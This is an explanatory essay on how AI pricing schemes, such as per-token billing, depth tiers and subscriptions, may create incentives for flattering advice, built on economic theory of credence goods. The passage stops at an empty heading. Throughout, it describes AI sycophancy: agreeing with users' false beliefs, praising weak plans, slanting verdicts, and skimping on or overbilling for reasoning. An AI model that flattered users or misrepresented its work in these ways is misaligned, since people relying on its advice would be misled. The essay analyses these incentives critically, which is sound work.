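# How per-query pricing and paid depth tiers affect the incentive to give flattering AI advice

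## How AI advice is priced and what flattery means here

People now ask AI systems for advice they might once have sought from a friend, an accountant or a careers adviser. The companies that run these systems charge by the question, by the amount of text, by the depth of the reasoning, by the month or by the result. Researchers have found that the systems often lean toward what the user hopes to hear, a pattern they call sycophancy. Pricing and sycophancy may be connected, because a company earns more when customers come back, and customers may come back for answers that please them. The strength of this incentive should depend on what the company charges for.

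Suppose a user wants to quit her job and start a catering business, and asks an AI system whether she should. She has $20,000 in savings, spends $4,000 a month and has no customers yet. The system's best assessment is that she should wait. A candid answer tells her so, whether or not she wants to hear it, while a pleasing one tells her to go ahead.

### One question, five bills

Under per-query pricing, the seller charges a fee for each question it answers. It earns the fee when the customer sends the question and incurs the cost when its computers generate the reply. If the fee is fixed, the seller keeps more of it after a short reply than a long one, and a follow-up question brings a second fee. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used to charge business customers in roughly this way, at message rates that varied with the model. Its autumn 2026 rate card for large organisations on token-based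 agreements replaces those rates with charges for text. The closest remaining charge to a per-query fee on the card is $10 per 1,000 web searches, and the customer also pays for the text that each search brings in.

Per-token pricing is a charge for each unit of text the model reads or produces. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Leaving aside a discount for text that the system has recently processed and can reuse, the bill is:

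charge = (input tokens × input rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

The strongest models have the highest rates. OpenAI charges developers who connect their software to its models $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its top model, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Its competitor Anthropic charges the same $8 and $40 for its own high-end model, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version.

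A 300-token question with a 1,000-token reply costs the user about 4 cents at Astra's rates and about 1 cent at Sol's. If the model first writes 15,000 tokens of reasoning, and these are billed as output, the same visible reply costs about 64 cents on Astra and 16 cents on Sol. Sellers usually bill for reasoning tokens and often hide them from the user. Because the seller earns revenue and incurs a cost on each token, its gain on the answer is the number of tokens times the mark-up, which is the price of a token minus the cost of providing it.

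A seller on these terms also has a reason to keep its answers short. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promotes both models as needing fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, and in its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, it estimates that the earlier GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than older models despite a higher price per token. Developers can run the same coding job on two models and compare the bills, so a seller that padded its output would lose them. The woman with the catering plan has no finished job to compare, so this kind of competition probably protects her less.

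A depth tier is a more expensive option that buys more computation or longer research on the same question. The seller earns more when the customer picks the deeper option and incurs the extra cost when the model does the additional work. Depth is often a setting. GPT-6.1 Sol has five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and for a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI advises developers to start at medium and go higher only if the gain in quality is worth the added time and tokens. The price per token is the same at every level, but a deeper answer costs more because it uses more tokens, and OpenAI warns business customers that this can change the total. Sellers also charge for depth through the choice of model. On the same rate card, the model behind GPT-6 Pro costs five times as much per token as the one behind ordinary GPT-6.

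The share of depth's price that is mark-up matters more for incentives than the price itself, and it is hard to observe from outside. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compared reasoning models with other models from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025 and found that the reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much per token on average. The ratio fell from 83 in the first of those quarters to about one half in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek entered at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du infers that the premium reflected market power and had little to do with cost. Four quarters of data cannot establish this, since the comparison does not hold other aspects of model quality constant and a newcomer may price low to win customers. Still, one entrant closed the gap quickly, which suggests that some sellers were earning substantial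 margins on depth.

Most individuals who pay for AI advice pay by subscription, which separates revenue from use. The seller earns money when a customer renews and spends money on every question the customer asks in between. OpenAI charges $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three more expensive plans, and Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* gives the price of the cheaper Go plan. Anthropic charges $100 for Claude Max, and AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* lists the prices of Claude Pro and Ultra.

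| Plan | Price per month | Depth available |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | A "Think" mode on a smaller model |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | A stronger model with adjustable reasoning |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | The Pro models, with a weekly message limit on GPT-6 Pro |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Opus; Fable only through extra usage credits |
| Claude Max | $100 | Fable, for up to half of the weekly allowance |
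| Claude Ultra | $200 | The same share for Fable, with twice Max's weekly allowance |

Google and Meta price their AI plans in the same range. *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Google cut its entry plan from $7.99 to $4.99 in June 2026, after lowering its top plan from $250 to $200, and that Meta was then testing plans from $7.99 to $19.99.

The plans bundle depth with quantity, so a consumer who wants a more thorough answer to one question may have to buy a month's subscription. The seller also risks losing money on heavy users. PYMNTS relays an estimate from the firm Finout that power users on a $200 Anthropic plan could consume $600 to $1,500 worth of usage at developer prices. The news site Forkast quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who used $110.42 worth of tokens in a single day on a $100-a-month plan. Those are list prices, and the seller's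 own costs are presumably lower, but within the month, subscribers who seldom ask questions are still the most profitable.

Sellers have responded with limits and with credits that customers can buy after reaching them, which brings back a charge for use. OpenAI's credits cover coding, office software and similar work but don't extend use of every chat model, so a career question in ChatGPT is mostly covered by the flat fee. But Anthropic offers Fable on the Claude Pro plan only through usage credits, so a subscriber who asks Fable the same question brings in new money.

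Under outcome-based pricing, the seller charges only when a defined result is recorded. The usual example is customer support, where the seller collects a fee when a case counts as resolved under the contract's definition. The seller bears the cost of every attempt, including the failures. This arrangement fits the catering question badly because the results that matter, such as whether a user's business is still trading in three years, come too late to bill for and depend on much besides the advice. The seller could instead charge when the user clicks a button to confirm that the answer helped, but the fee would then depend on her approval, which makes it a form of satisfaction-contingent pay.

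### Who pays

Only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use, although sign-ups are growing, according to Bisaha (2026), *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR. The figure leaves out seats that employers buy and apps whose makers pay for the tokens. Even so, most private users who ask AI about quitting a job pay nothing for the answer.

The seller pays for free answers and has to recover the cost elsewhere, for instance from users who later upgrade or from advertising. When OpenAI introduced the Go plan, it announced that it would test ads on the free and Go tiers in the United States and keep the more expensive plans ad-free. By June 2026, the plan comparison in OpenAI's *Pricing* included a notice that Go may include ads. Any effect of per-query or per-token prices on flattery would therefore reach most private users only indirectly,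 through models that companies train for both paying and non-paying customers.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy means shifting an answer away from the adviser's best assessment and toward what the user believes or wants to hear. Three forms of it are relevant to advice, and the catering plan can illustrate each.

One form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false belief. A user writes that her savings will last a year, though her own figures show five months, and the model bases its answer on the year. Another form is endorsing conduct. She mentions that she will resign before telling her husband, and the model calls this brave without considering how it might affect him or the marriage. The last is praising work. She pastes in a business plan that leaves out rent and wages, and the model calls it excellent. Flattery is praise or validation given regardless of merit, so it covers the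 last two cases but not the first, though all three are sycophantic.

These distinctions matter because researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for all of these behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by the behaviour they examined. Forty-four dealt with open agreement with a user's factual or logical error, 30 with adopting the user's opinion or moral stance, and only 12 with explicit praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Some papers fell into more than one group. Much of the literature therefore concerns agreement with errors, while someone seeking personal advice is at least as likely to meet the other two forms.

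A model that is prone to one form of flattery may also be less prone to another. Ye and colleagues point to two tests that rank the same models in opposite order. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and the acceptance of a user's framing in personal advice, ranks it as the least. A pricing scheme could likewise encourage one form without affecting another, so a result about praise is, by itself, weak evidence about factual agreement.

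Specialists also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The group's average ratings gave a stable ordering, but individual researchers agreed weakly with one another, with a single-rater reliability of 0.18 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference scored 0.21, close to neutral. Where the user's opinions or claims were at stake, subtle methods such as selective evidence scored about as high as open agreement (1.20 against 1.13).

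That last result supports defining sycophancy by the assessment rather than the wording. A reply that lists three strengths of the catering plan but omits the five-month limit can be sycophantic even if every sentence is true, because it moves the user away from what the adviser would conclude.

Courtesy does not change the assessment. A model can thank her for the detail, acknowledge that the job is making her miserable and still tell her to wait. Reassurance is also legitimate when the welcome answer is the adviser's best assessment. If she had written that she had two years of savings and three signed contracts, "your plan looks sound" could be correct. In their survey, Ye and colleagues accordingly treated agreement with accurate beliefs, and sympathy only where the situation calls for it, as the opposite of sycophancy.

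One way to tell the cases apart is to keep the facts fixed and change what the user hopes for. If the verdict on the same savings and empty order book flips when she writes that she would rather stay in her job, her hopes are driving it. But a user's view can carry information, since her knowledge of her trade may be better than the model's. The 2025 definition by Atwell and colleagues, which Ye and colleagues discuss, therefore counts only the part of the shift that exceeds what a rational reasoner would make on the same evidence. Warmth and sycophancy are harder to separate in real systems than on paper. Ye and colleagues also cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic.

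### The question in two parts

Advice about quitting a job is a credence good, meaning a good or service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge, even after using it. If a buyer quits to start a business and it fails, she cannot tell bad advice from bad luck, and if she stays in her job, she never learns how the business would have gone. Mark-ups are central to the economic theory of sellers who know more than such buyers. When the advice is flattering, the buyer may also pay for the pleasure of the answer itself.

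Pricing encourages flattery only if the seller earns more by selling more answers or more expensive ones, and pleasing the user increases those sales. Per-query pricing meets the first condition because each answer brings a fee, but whether it meets the second is unclear. A user told to go ahead may end the conversation, while one told to wait and what would have to change may ask several more paid questions. Flattery may also earn less under per-token pricing, since a cheerful yes is very short and a candid reply with a monthly budget is longer. With a depth tier, a user who hears yes may see no reason to buy a second look, or she may pay for a longer report that confirms it.

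Ye and colleagues found that 74.5% of the researchers they surveyed agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. This is expert opinion about what users like, and it doesn't show that users would pay for more answers. Few studies have varied the price of AI advice and measured flattery in the same experiment, so most of the available evidence addresses pricing and flattery separately. Under a flat subscription, each further answer within the month adds cost but no revenue, so flattery can raise revenue only by getting the user to renew or move up a plan.

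## The theory of selling expertise that buyers cannot check

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods to an older classification of goods, and economists have studied them since. Its typical example was the repair trade, where the mechanic who finds the fault also sells the repair. Later models of doctors, mechanics and other experts often contradicted one another. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traced most of the contradictions to a few assumptions and built a single model that reproduces the main results as those assumptions change.

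Some evidence supports this worry. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study that found the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. They also cite American research showing that the frequency of caesarean births responded to the difference in fees. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) applies the same framework to AI, reasoning that when people consult a system as a primary source, it becomes an expert whose expertise they cannot adequately evaluate.

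### A problem, a diagnosis and a bill

In the model, a buyer knows that something is wrong but not how serious it is. The problem is major with probability h and minor otherwise. A cheap treatment fixes only a minor problem, while a costly treatment fixes either. The seller posts a price for each treatment, and the buyer decides whether to visit. The seller then learns which problem the buyer has, recommends a treatment, provides one and charges for it. The buyer's payoff is v if the problem is fixed and zero otherwise, minus the price and the cost of the visit.

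The buyer is satisfied in three of the four combinations of problem and treatment. Only someone with a major problem who gets the cheap treatment finds out that something went wrong. A driver who needed oil and paid for a new engine leaves with a working car and cannot tell that oil would have been enough.

The seller can cheat in three ways. Overtreatment is selling the costly treatment to someone with a minor problem, and undertreatment is selling the cheap one to someone with a major problem. Overcharging is providing the cheap treatment and billing for the costly one. For an AI service, the treatments are a quick answer and a deep one, and overcharging would mean billing for reasoning the system never did.

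*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) distinguishes buyers who do not know what they need but can observe the result, like the driver who can tell whether the car starts, from buyers who find quality hard to judge even after purchase. The 2006 model is about the first kind. The woman with the catering plan has both problems, because she does not know how much analysis her question needs and may never learn whether the advice was good.

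### What each safeguard prevents

Liability means that the seller cannot undertreat, that is, provide the cheap treatment when the buyer needs the expensive one, for instance because a court would punish it. Verifiability means that the buyer can observe and prove which treatment the seller provided, as when a mechanic hands over the old part, so the seller cannot overcharge by billing for a treatment it did not provide. Overtreatment is still possible when both conditions hold, because a buyer who knows that the mechanic replaced the part may not know whether it needed replacing.

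If the seller is liable but the buyer cannot verify the treatment, the seller has no reason to overtreat, because it can do the minor repair and bill for the major one. Charging a single price for both repairs removes the incentive to overcharge. If the seller is not liable and the buyer cannot verify the treatment, the seller always does the minor repair and bills for the major one. Buyers who foresee this buy only if the price is worth paying for a minor repair that may fail, and if they value a solution too little, the market disappears.

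Dulleck and Kerschbamer use "commitment" to mean that a buyer must go through with a treatment once the seller has recommended it. This prevents buyers from paying for several diagnoses. Without commitment, sellers may specialise if buyers cannot verify the treatment and second opinions are cheap. For example, drivers then try a backyard garage first and go to a certified dealer if the problem turns out to be major.

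Committing to posted prices also lets buyers work out in advance what the seller will want to recommend. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a model by Hugh Richardson in which the seller commits only to the price of the basic treatment and names the price of an upgrade after the diagnosis. Buyers know that their problem may be serious, so they will pay more for the upgrade than it adds to the seller's costs, and the seller recommends it every time. Per-token pricing falls between these two cases, since the company publishes the price of a token but usually cannot tell the user how many tokens an answer will take.

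### Why equal mark-ups make honest advice optimal

Suppose that buyers can verify the treatment but the seller is not liable for the result. The seller then earns the mark-up on whichever treatment it provides. If the costly treatment has the larger mark-up, the seller recommends it to everyone, and if the cheap one does, everyone gets that. The diagnosis stops affecting the seller's income only when

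price of costly treatment − its cost = price of cheap treatment − its cost

At that point the seller has nothing to gain by misreporting what it found.

A seller would choose such prices because buyers can infer its incentives from the price list and will pay less for biased advice. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) gives a numerical example. The two treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, a solution is worth 10 to the buyer, half of all problems are major, and prices are whole numbers. A seller that accepts a profit of 1 can charge 3 and 7, which equalises the mark-ups, and the buyer then gains 5 on average. A buyer who always gets the costly treatment at 7 gains 3, and one who always gets the cheap treatment at 3 gains 2. Competing sellers therefore lose buyers unless they equalise the mark-ups. With neither verifiability nor liability,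 the market's predicted total income falls by half.

The result depends on buyers knowing the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. It also depends on the seller telling the truth when lying would earn no more, which even a slight dislike of cheating would ensure. The model also assumes that the seller's diagnosis is competent. Equal mark-ups give the seller no reason to diagnose carefully, even though they remove the reason to lie about the diagnosis.

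### A quick answer and a deep answer

In a hypothetical example, an AI company offers a quick answer that costs it $0.02 to produce and a deep answer that costs it $1.00.

| | Quick answer | Deep answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | $0.02 | $1.00 |
| Original price | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Mark-up at the original price | $0.08 | $1.00 |
| Equalising price | $0.50 | $1.48 |
| Mark-up at the equalising price | $0.48 | $0.48 |
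| Mark-up when a flat fee covers both | −$0.02 | −$1.00 |

At the original prices, the seller earns 92 cents more from a deep answer than from a quick one, so it gains by recommending the deep answer every time, even to users whose question the quick answer would settle. The incentive depends on the profit from each sale in cents, even though the quick answer has the higher markup, selling for five times its cost while the deep answer sells for only twice. Pricing the quick answer at $0.50 and the deep one at $1.48 removes the incentive because the seller earns 48 cents from either.

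Any two prices 98 cents apart would work equally well, because the two answers differ in cost by 98 cents. The seller can therefore choose prices that leave both it and its users better off. Suppose one question in five needs depth and the seller currently sells everyone the deep answer for $2.00, earning $1.00 each time. If it charged $1.52 and $2.50 instead and recommended honestly, it would earn $1.50 per question, and users would pay about $1.72 on average. The gain comes from saving 98 cents on each of the four questions in five that don't need depth.

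But the quick answer now costs $1.52, up from 10 cents, so a user who looks only at price levels will think it a bad deal. Erlei and Meub report that the AI agents they used as buyers paid attention to prices and overlooked mark-ups.

Per-token pricing with a constant profit on each token cannot equalise mark-ups, because an answer with twenty times the tokens earns twenty times the profit. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a provider that charges 25% above cost. Its light mode is 70% accurate and costs $0.25 to run, and its heavy mode is 90% accurate and costs $1.00. Switching to the heavy mode raises the provider's profit from about 6 cents to 25 cents. For a user who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, the switch adds 40 cents of value and 94 cents to the bill. The user stays because the only competitor offers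 even less for the money.

Artola Velasco and colleagues then simulated such markets, using the measured accuracy and token use of open models on mathematics, science and general question-answering tests. With the 25% margin, the best achievable total value for users and providers was up to 19% higher than what the market reached. This gap depends on how much they assumed users value accuracy.

Competition prevents overselling in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model because each seller can set its two prices freely. In Artola Velasco and colleagues' model, the price of computation is fixed, so providers compete only through how much of it they use, and overselling persists. When users always choose the best offer, the leading provider uses as much computation as it can while still offering more value than any rival could. This happens even though users know the average quality of every offer.

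### Flat fees and the opposite temptation

Under a subscription, the seller is tempted to undertreat rather than oversell, because the subscriber pays nothing extra for another answer. The seller saves 98 cents whenever it gives a short answer from a cheap model instead of a deep one, and 20 deep answers would use up a $20 monthly fee.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a single price for all treatments keeps sellers honest only if they are liable for poor results. Health maintenance organisations in the United States provide care for a fixed payment per member, and patients complain that they often supply inexpensive treatment when an expensive one is necessary. AI companies that sell subscriptions also receive a fixed payment, and they probably have very little liability for advice on something like a catering business, because it would be hard to prove in court that a longer answer would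 have saved the business.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, compare metered and fixed prices directly. In their model, a company answers users' requests with computing power from a cloud provider, and one of the two decides how many attempts the system makes at each request. Under metered billing, more attempts bring in more revenue. Under a fixed price they bring only more cost, so metering can lead to too much computation and a fixed price to too little. Which error is worse depends on what a correct answer is worth to the user. When extra computation makes a correct answer more likely, it is worthwhile if that value exceeds

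(change in expected loss from wrong answers + cost of extra waiting + extra computing cost) ÷ increase in the chance of a correct answer

If the deep answer in the illustration is correct 20 percentage points more often, the extra 98 cents is well spent when a correct answer is worth more than $4.90, ignoring any harm from wrong answers and the time spent waiting. A correct answer is probably worth less than that to someone settling a bet about a film's release date, so a provider with metered billing would tend to sell them too much reasoning. It is worth far more to the woman about to risk $20,000, so a provider charging a flat fee would tend to give her too little, provided that deeper reasoning improves this kind of advice at all.

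Feng and Stiller also measured five model deployments on 106 programming tasks. For the three with available price lists, metered bills rose faster than computing costs in every configuration tested, so the extra computation carried a mark-up. A seller charging a fixed price is less tempted to skimp when extra computation costs it nothing. In their model, a company that pays its cloud provider a fixed fee for capacity earns the same from a large computing budget as from a small one. A company whose own chips stand idle at night is in a similar position.

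A seller that skimps also risks losing subscribers. Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, models a provider that can send each task to a standard model or a slower reasoning model. The provider minimises its computing costs plus a penalty for every task the user abandons. If both models are worth the wait, the user keeps trying until one succeeds, and the provider chooses the model with the lower cost per success. At the costs in the illustration, that is the standard model unless it succeeds less than one-fiftieth as often as the reasoning model. Mahmood finds that the conflict between the provider's interests and users' interests becomes extreme when users are unlikely to unsubscribe. The provider may then gain by slowing its models so that users give up on expensive tasks.

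In Mahmood's model, users can tell whether an answer worked and ask again if it didn't, so a provider that gives a cheap, bad answer has to produce another. Users who can't recognise a bad answer won't ask again, so the incentive to skimp is likely to be stronger for personal advice, which is harder to check, than for the mathematical proofs in Mahmood's example.

Competition between sellers may limit skimping on quality. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, considers sellers who all charge the same fixed price, with buyers seeing only a noisy signal of each seller's quality. If buyers always bought from a lone seller, it would exploit their trust by lowering quality. With more sellers, one that skimps is less likely to look like the best, so it has less to gain. But if the signal is too noisy, no trade takes place, regardless of the number of sellers. AI subscribers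 get fairly clear signals about some tasks, such as whether a program runs, and very few about career advice. A company could therefore compete hard on programming and still skimp on career advice.

### How well the model fits AI

The expert in the model diagnoses the problem before recommending a treatment, but on many AI services the user chooses the tier before the system has seen the question. The company can still influence that choice through its prices and default settings. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. The user can keep the default, change it or leave. The default affects how much reasoning users get only if they value the convenience of not changing it. Otherwise they get the amount that is best for them, provided they know how much the extra reasoning improves accuracy.

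Users may also overtreat themselves. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a proposal for a commodity market in AI computation, says most buyers send every prompt to the most expensive model. It attributes this to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 finding that buyers rationally default to the expensive option, but in that work buyers get the expensive treatment regardless of need only under certain price lists. *The Graded Kilobyte* also points out that nobody can observe how difficult a prompt is until a model has answered it. This is a bigger problem for applying the theory to AI, because the theory assumes the expert always knows what the buyer needs.

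The closest match to that expert is a router, software that decides which model answers each question. OpenAI described one when it introduced GPT-5 in 2025. The company gains from sending too many questions to the deep model if the user pays by the token, and from sending too few if the user subscribes.

Verifiability is also doubtful, because sellers often hide the reasoning they bill for. At the illustration's original prices, a seller that passed off a quick answer as a deep one would keep $1.98 instead of $1.00. Sellers also face little liability, so the main protection left is their reputation, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that reputation can make matters worse in some models.

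*Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) shows that a seller may discriminate between customers through the amount of advice it offers, a possibility that also arises with tiered plans. If customers differ mainly in how costly their problems are likely to be, some of them get more than they need. If they differ mainly in how much they value a solution, the 2006 survey reports undertreatment instead. Both results require market power, so they matter less where several companies offer similar plans.

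The model also leaves out the chance to try the quick answer first. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) studies a buyer who may start with the cheap treatment and move to the costly one if it fails. Payment depends only on the buyer's own report. The main loss is delay, and if delay doesn't matter to the parties, they can always reach the efficient outcome. An AI user usually waits only seconds or minutes. If one question in five needs depth, starting with the quick answer costs the seller 22 cents per question on average, and a perfect diagnosis at the outset would reduce that only to 21.6 cents. So the missing diagnosis hardly matters for AI, as long as the user can recognise when a quick answer has failed.

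A seller can also use a cheap first treatment to get buyers to return and pay again. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which some sellers are honest and others opportunistic, and a buyer whose problem persists can return to the first seller or search for another. Returning takes less effort than searching, so the buyer goes back even after realising that the seller cheated. As a result, an opportunistic seller may overtreat buyers with minor problems and undertreat buyers with serious ones. At the original prices in the illustration, the seller earns $1.00 from a user with a hard question who buys the deep answer straight away, and $1.08 if she first buys a quick answer and then has to upgrade.

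In the 2006 model, a higher mark-up on depth than on a quick answer leads only to overtreatment. By contrast, Xu and colleagues find that as the serious treatment becomes more profitable, overtreatment falls and undertreatment rises, because buyers grow suspicious of sellers who recommend it.

Their result also weakens the case for equal mark-ups. Their main model assumes that the serious treatment is more profitable, but the same arithmetic applies when prices equalise the mark-ups. The seller would then earn 48 cents by selling the deep answer at once and 96 cents by selling a quick one first. Equal mark-ups would therefore remove the reason to oversell but give the seller more reason to start with an inadequate answer.

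The hook works only if the buyer discovers that the first treatment failed, and the woman with the catering plan may not. But a quick answer can itself give her a reason to upgrade, for example by ending with an offer to analyse her rent, wages and local competition in depth. She cannot tell whether the offer is sound advice or a sales pitch. She can upgrade with one click, but to use a rival service she would have to explain her whole situation again.

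### Buyers who care only about the solution

This theory has implications for pricing but no direct ones for flattery. It assumes that buyers gain v if their problem goes away and nothing otherwise, so they take no pleasure in good news and have no hopes for a seller to exploit. Dulleck and Kerschbamer come closest to discussing flattery when they remark that insured patients may ask for unnecessary treatments with pleasant side effects, such as massages. But those patients want more treatment, not a more agreeable diagnosis.

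In the two-tier example, a quick answer could cost 2 cents to produce and sell for the same price whether it praises the catering plan or tells her to wait. Likewise, a flattering deep report could have the same cost and price as a candid one of equal length. The mark-ups therefore give the seller a reason to favour one depth over another, but not one verdict over another. Skimping might produce flattery by accident if the flattering answer is shorter, but the seller would gain from the lower production cost, not from pleasing her. If she is more likely to come back after a welcome answer, however, the seller has a reason to flatter her even when the mark-ups are equal, because each return earns another 48 cents.

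## The theory of advisers who tell buyers what they already believe

Economists have proposed several reasons why advisers might profit from agreeing with buyers. Buyers may enjoy hearing that they are right, or they may take agreement as a sign of the adviser's competence. Their opinion may determine the adviser's pay. They may also check only the answers that surprise them, so errors in agreeable answers go unnoticed. Competition and later verification, the usual remedies for bad advice, reduce some of these incentives much more than others.

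### What a returning customer is worth

The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from any real service. A company earns a margin of $0.50 on each question. A customer returns with another question with probability 0.8 after a pleasing answer and 0.7 after a candid one. If the company always gives the same kind of answer, then

value of a customer = margin ÷ (1 − probability of return)

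The totals, including the first question, are $0.50 ÷ 0.2 = $2.50 for pleasing answers and $0.50 ÷ 0.3 = $1.67 for candid ones. Pleasing the customer is worth 83 cents more, and equal mark-ups would not change this.

Now suppose a customer who detects a pleasing answer leaves for good. If she detects it with probability q, her chance of returning falls to 0.8 × (1 − q). That equals 0.7, her chance of returning after a candid answer, when q is 12.5%, so candour earns more once detection exceeds 12.5%. The margin affects how much the company gains or loses by flattering, but not this threshold, which depends only on customers' behaviour. A company earning 5 cents a question would face the same 12.5%, but would gain only about 8 cents from undetected flattery.

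The calculation assumes that the customer detects the flattery before her next question. If she finds out only after five more questions, there is just a one-in-three chance that she would still have been a customer by then even without the flattery. The woman with the catering plan may need years to find out, if she ever does. However, candid answers may lead to more follow-up questions. If each candid visit led to half an extra paid question on average, it would earn 75 cents, and a customer who received candid answers would also be worth $2.50.

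Under a subscription, the company earns nothing from extra questions but still gains when a subscriber renews. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 100 quick questions that cost the company 2 cents each, leaving $18. If she renews with probability 0.8 after a month of pleasing answers and 0.7 after a month of candid ones, the company can expect to earn a total of $90 from her with pleasing answers and $60 with candid ones. Extra questions reduce this profit. If the pleasing answers led her to ask 50 more each month, the $90 would fall to $85.

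One flattering answer probably has less effect on whether a subscriber renews than on whether a user asks another question, because the subscriber is also judging a month of recipes, translations and spreadsheets. But a renewal is worth more than another question, and at these numbers, a flattering style that raised the monthly renewal rate from 79% to 80% would add $4.29 to the value of each subscriber.

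### Buyers who enjoy agreement

The simplest reason for customers to return is that they like being told they are right. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, built a theory of newspapers on this assumption. A paper receives some data and can slant its report toward what readers believe. A reader's benefit from the paper is

u − c × slant² − k × (report − belief)² − price

where u is the basic value of reading it, c is the reader's dislike of slant and k is the taste for confirmation. Readers therefore want some slant but not unlimited slant. The report that suits them best lies a share k ÷ (c + k) of the way from the data to their belief. Suppose the woman with the catering plan thinks it has an 80% chance of success and the evidence suggests 30%. If c and k are equal, the answer she would pay most for is 55%.

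Competition doesn't lower that figure. When readers share a belief, a rival does best by offering them the same slant at a lower price. If readers care only about information, so that k is zero, there is no slant with one paper or two, and the second paper only drives the price from u to zero. When readers disagree, as they do about politics, competing papers slant toward opposite extremes, but someone who reads both can use each to correct for the other's bias. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does.

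That protection is probably weaker with AI. A newspaper prints one story for all its readers, while a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user. If the woman tells two rival chatbots that she longs to quit, she may get two answers slanted the same way. To get a competing view, as she could from an opposing newspaper, she would have to hide her hopes or present the plan as someone else's.

In this theory, readers never learn the truth, so verification can affect the answer only through the cost of slanting, which Mullainathan and Shleifer say could also be a cost to the seller's reputation. If better verification tripled c in the catering example, the best-selling answer would fall from 55% to 42.5%, still above the 30% that the evidence supports.

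The newspaper in their model is also more like a subscription service than one that charges per question. It announces its price and slant before the data arrive, and readers decide whether to buy based on their average experience. The paper slants its stories even though no single story earns extra money, so a flat fee does not remove the incentive to slant when readers want their beliefs confirmed.

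### Buyers who judge quality by agreement

Buyers who want only the truth can also reward agreement. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) gives the example of a newspaper that reports a successful cold-fusion experiment. A reader who thinks such a result very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor sources. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy will therefore hesitate to print surprising news, even when it believes the news is true.

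In this theory, a question has two possible answers and the buyer leans toward one of them. A high-quality source always knows the truth and reports it. A normal source can be wrong and can also misreport what it finds. The buyer doesn't know which kind of source she has, and the source's future profits depend on her estimate of its quality.

Suppose a buyer is 70% confident that her plan will work, and a normal adviser is right 80% of the time. She would expect a perfect adviser to say yes 70% of the time, but an honest normal adviser to say yes only 62% of the time, because some of its errors turn a true yes into a no. If she never learns the truth, the normal adviser protects its reputation by saying yes as often as the perfect one. To do so, it has to say yes in about 21% of the cases where its own finding is no.

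Verification is much more effective here than when buyers like having their beliefs confirmed. A buyer who learns the truth and sees that the adviser got it wrong knows that the adviser isn't high-quality. As the chance of learning the truth rises, misreporting falls, and it stops completely before that chance reaches certainty. Competition also helps, because rivals can expose a false report. With enough independent rivals, the bias disappears. But if one owner controls all the outlets, adding more has no effect, since they confirm one another's reports. By the same reasoning, several AI apps that run on one company's model may provide little check on each other.

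Competition can also fail to keep sources honest when buyers hold different beliefs. Gentzkow and Shapiro find that the sources may then split the market, each serving one group and leaning toward that group's view, or they may all report honestly.

They also looked for evidence that could distinguish their theory from the explanation that people like having their beliefs confirmed. American weather forecasters, whose errors come to light within a day, are well calibrated. When they give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. From 1994 to 2000, sports editors at the *New York Times* picked the Giants to beat the betting line somewhat more often than average, and the Jets less often. A newspaper trying to please local fans would have favoured both. Two teams are a small sample, but the pattern fits the view that quick feedback keeps advisers honest even when readers care about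 the result.

This kind of bias may hurt the seller too. Buyers would pay more for an unbiased report, and Gentzkow and Shapiro show that when high-quality sources are rare, sellers can earn more if something forces them to report truthfully. An AI company in this position would want to prove that it was candid, but promising candour wouldn't be enough, because a company that flatters can make the same promise.

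### Advisers paid on approval

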